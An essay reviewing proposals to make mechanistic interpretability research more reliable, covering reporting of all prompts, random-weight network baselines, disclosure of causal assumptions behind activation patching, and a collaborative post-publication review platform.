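Suppose a team keeps trying prompts until it has ten successes, and publishes only those. On average it will need about 14 tries if its method fails on 26% of prompts, 40 if it fails on 75%, and 200 if it fails on 95%. Readers see ten successes in every case, so they learn only that the method sometimes works. If the team had chosen 40 prompts in advance, succeeded on ten and reported all 40 results, readers could put the success rate between about 13% and 41%.

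Fixing the prompts in advance doesn't help if they are unrepresentative. The 26% limit applies only to the kind of prompt the team drew from, so ten easy prompts support a claim only about easy prompts. Even a complete log of famous phrases like Udell's would be weak evidence about ordinary text.

The best objection to prompt logs is that there is no clear definition of a try. Researchers mistype prompts, test half-built code, and rerun the same sentence with a different threshold. A success rate that counted these alongside serious attempts would be meaningless. A team could instead log its early attempts without calculating a rate from them. Once the method was finished, it would draw new prompts and report every result, much as machine-learning researchers test a model on data held back from training.

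Software can record prompts automatically, but people have to judge the results, and a log's reliability depends on the team that keeps it. Gao's team needed about one researcher-day to explain each circuit by hand, and at that pace 50 prompts would take ten working weeks. Lan and colleagues suggest a looser rule for interpretability papers: evaluate on random or complete datasets and report the negative cases. Neither they nor Vaccaro tested whether such rules change what researchers publish.

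### Running the method on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods can return plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. They cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable SAE features in untrained transformers, and a proof by Sutter and colleagues that current methods for matching a network to an algorithm can, in general, succeed on random networks.

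Their remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on $B$ copies with random weights. Each run gives a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. If $k$ of the random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. If even one random copy matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer significant. Researchers who test many components this way need a stricter threshold, because each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. To test 12 layers and keep the overall risk of a false positive to at most 5%, a simple correction requires a p-value of about 0.004 for each layer, which takes at least 239 random copies.

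Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three sets of probes. The first set was trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using each layer of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 20 random copies. A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review. The second set identified parts of speech, and only the probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies. The third set predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names using a small Pythia model, and the probes on the model's final layers clearly beat those on its random copies.

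The test removed some findings and kept others, as a useful control should, but there is no ground truth to check whether it removed the right ones. Méloux and colleagues claim that randomising all the weights leaves no "dead salmons" (spurious findings), but their formula allows up to 5% of them through.

They did not apply the test to circuits, where it runs into a practical problem. The usual faithfulness score divides by the difference in performance between the full model and a fully ablated one. An untrained network performs at about chance level with or without ablation, so the score divides by something close to zero. A researcher could instead measure how well a circuit reproduces the random network's output, or keep the trained model and scramble the task, as Drori did.

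Each random copy also needs its own search. This takes little compute for gradient-based searches on GPT-2 small, but for methods that rely on transcoders, the researcher would have to train a new transcoder for each copy. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that this training takes 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B, so 20 copies would take about 4,200 hours.

Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar". It catches methods that would find a circuit in any network, but if several different circuits fit a trained network, all of them might pass. It also doesn't reveal circuit searches that researchers abandoned. Probing researchers have compared trained networks with random ones since at least 2018, and the BlackboxNLP track for reproducing interpretability results now asks for random baselines.

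### Stating the causal assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu proposed that researchers who make a causal claim, such as that certain attention heads produce a behaviour, should state what has to be true for their experiments to support it. Economists already follow a similar convention for causal claims.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the circuit includes every route by which the model produces the behaviour, patching doesn't activate a parallel route that is normally idle, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. These assumptions can fail, and Lin and Liu cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching a direction in a model's activations can change the output as predicted even though the behaviour doesn't normally depend on that direction.

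Under the proposed rules, researchers would say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and which method supports it. In the main text, they would number their assumptions and give reasons to believe them. For each core assumption, they would run a test, show how the result changes if the assumption is false, or say what evidence would count against it. They would also explain which of their conclusions would still hold if an assumption failed. These rules would expose explanations that rest on untested assumptions. Drori, for example, found that a pruned circuit's parts sometimes behaved differently from the same parts in the full model. If a paper listed "pruning doesn't change what the remaining parts do" as an assumption, readers would know to check it.

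Lin and Liu support their proposal with audits of published work. In the larger audit, two people coded 30 interpretability papers, and neither found a section devoted to such assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, so this result is almost no evidence about whether the main texts contain such sections. The coders also agreed poorly on whether the papers disclosed any assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26.

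A smaller audit gives better evidence because the coder searched the full text of ten papers. None had a section dedicated to its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The coder also recorded that none included a test that could prove an assumption false. This is doubtful for the IOI paper, whose completeness test directly checks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say the results can't show how common the problem is.

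The most serious objection is that authors would fill the new section with stock phrases. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to look for substance, but they also offer templates that authors can copy. Authors could also avoid the rules by removing causal words, though readers might still draw a causal conclusion from the diagram. Lin and Liu ask the major machine-learning conferences to add the rules to their checklists but don't name any that have. Their case relies on the example of economics. They concede that disputes over causes continue in that field, and they offer no evidence that disclosure made economists' findings more reliable.

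### Continuous collaborative reviewing

Peer review ends when a paper is published, but researchers often find problems later. Lan and colleagues propose a platform where researchers could add comments, replications, and partial or negative results to a claim at any time. Each contribution would have a repository for its hypotheses, code and evidence, so someone else could continue a stalled investigation. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews and partial results, much as programmers do on GitHub. Over time, the community would turn what it learned into guidelines that anyone could challenge with new evidence.

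The main example given for shared pages on research questions is the dispute between Chughtai's team and Stander's over how neural networks compute group operations. Wu and colleagues later reconciled the two accounts. A shared page could have shown the conflict as soon as Stander's paper appeared in 2024 and kept readers from relying on either account alone.

The example also shows the limits of the proposal. Wu's team settled the dispute by building a framework that covered both explanations, which took a research project rather than a comment. A platform might have drawn attention to the conflict sooner, but someone would still have had to do the research, which the ordinary system of papers did eventually produce.

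Lan and colleagues also give a smaller example that suits their proposal better. In a comment on a LessWrong post, a researcher reported testing the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter way to check explanations. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original gap between the two names' scores, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the figures. This result is too small for a paper, and somebody may have resolved the question since, but readers of the IOI paper cannot easily find out.

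The platform would also record which claims depend on which evidence, and would warn people following a claim if a result it was built on turned out to be wrong. Such a warning could have helped people who read only the first of Google DeepMind's factual recall posts, which included a flawed result about a baseball neuron.

The platform depends on people using it, but Lan and colleagues say that they have not yet gathered any users and hope to test the idea through surveys and workshops. They expect a public record of contributions to attract researchers, but the record will help someone's career only if employers value it, and employers have no reason to do so until many researchers take part. Udell's report drew no discussion even on LessWrong, which already has users.

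To control spam and weak arguments, Lan and colleagues suggest votes, an optional view limited to verified experts, and AI systems that check whether an argument is sound. These filters could also hide the contributions that most need a place to be published, such as an unknown student's report of an unsuccessful search for a circuit.

No trial has shown that the platform would work, and Lan and colleagues say that nobody should trust its guidelines until researchers have tested and refined them. They point to similar rules in other fields, such as the minimum reporting standards for experiments that measure gene activity, but experts can write such standards without a permanent online community. Two existing projects do part of what the platform would do. ARBOR, run by David Bau's laboratory, lets researchers post questions and partial results about reasoning models and find collaborators.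 Second Look Research aims to replicate interpretability and AI safety studies itself and publish the code, so it doesn't depend on attracting many volunteers.
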